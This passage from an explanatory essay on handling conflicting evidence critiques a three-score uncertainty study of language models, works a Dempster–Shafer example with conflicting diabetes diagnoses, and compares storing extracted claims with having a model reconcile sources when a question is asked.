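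Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache emphasise "hyper-truth", where the three scores add up to more than 1. This happened in 66% of the free answers, but it is a poor sign of conflict, since it was slightly more common for ignorance (55%) than for paradox (50%). The 66% is also below the 83% expected from random scores, because three random scores between 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 only one time in six. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache argue that 66% is high because they mistakenly put the random rate at 50%.

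The study doesn't establish that three scores are better than a single probability, because it also collected a plain yes-or-no probability from the models but left it out of the comparison of results. Even if three scores are better, two may be enough, because separate scores for and against a statement already distinguish "both" from "neither". The study also used only one sentence for each category, so the differences may come from the particular sentences.

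Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, repeated an earlier version of the experiment on models from five other companies. Mistral Medium 3.1 usually gave T = 0, I = 1 and F = 0 for both the paradox and the sentence about stars. Mason then asked each model to list what it could not evaluate and why. The lists for the two sentences shared less than 10% of their vocabulary, which Mason takes as evidence that words preserve a distinction that the scores lose. This proves little, because sentences about stars and about self-reference would have different vocabularies anyway. More convincingly, three of the models raised the same main issues when Mason dropped the scores and asked only what made each sentence hard to judge. A doctor would likewise learn more from being told that the clinic and the laboratory disagree than from seeing three scores.

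If a program needs numbers, Dempster–Shafer theory is a better-understood option. It distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possibilities, and mass on the full set represents ignorance. Suppose the patient has exactly one of the two types. The clinic's report puts 0.8 on type 1 and 0.2 on "either", and the laboratory's puts 0.8 on type 2 and 0.2 on "either". Multiplying the masses gives:

- 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on "type 1 and type 2", which is impossible. This is the conflict, K.
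- 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on type 1, and the same on type 2.
- 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on "either".

If neither department had tested the patient, all the mass would be on "either" and K would be 0. A single probability would be 50% whether the departments disagreed or had run no tests. The usual next step is to divide the remaining masses by 1 − K, which gives about 44%, 44% and 11% and removes the conflict from the result. *InfoGatherer* (2026) therefore recommends recording K separately instead of treating it as ignorance. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) lets a designer choose how much of the conflict to convert into general uncertainty. Converting more makes a system more likely to decline to answer, which suits a hospital better than a casual web search. With either approach, someone still has to justify the initial masses of 0.8.

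### Store the claims or reconcile them later?

A designer can have a model extract claims from documents in advance and store each claim with its source. Alternatively, the designer can store only the documents and have the model reconcile them whenever someone asks a question.

A program can apply any of the methods in earlier sections to stored claims. For example, it can use a rule to find the conflict between T1 and T2 every time it runs, without relying on a model to report it. But extraction can create false conflicts by removing context. Some of CLAIRE's false alarms occurred because the extracted facts had lost their dates, and a program that stored the three Toyota dates without the events they referred to would have the same problem.

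A language model that reconciles conflicting sources when a user asks a question can keep their context and focus on what the user needs. If the sources disagree about which type of diabetes a patient has, the conflict doesn't matter to a doctor who asks only whether the patient has diabetes. The risks are that the model may adopt one source's claim without mentioning the conflict, and that its answer may change with the order of the documents.

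The two approaches work well together. The hospital can store each claim with its source, its date and a link to the original passage, and use rules to find possible conflicts. When a doctor asks a question, the program can give the model the conflicting passages and tell it that they conflict and, if known, why. Cattan and colleagues' results with correct labels suggest that this would help, although they tested web searches, not medical records. The program can also show the doctor its own warning, so the conflict over the patient's diagnosis is visible even if the model's summary mentions only type 2.
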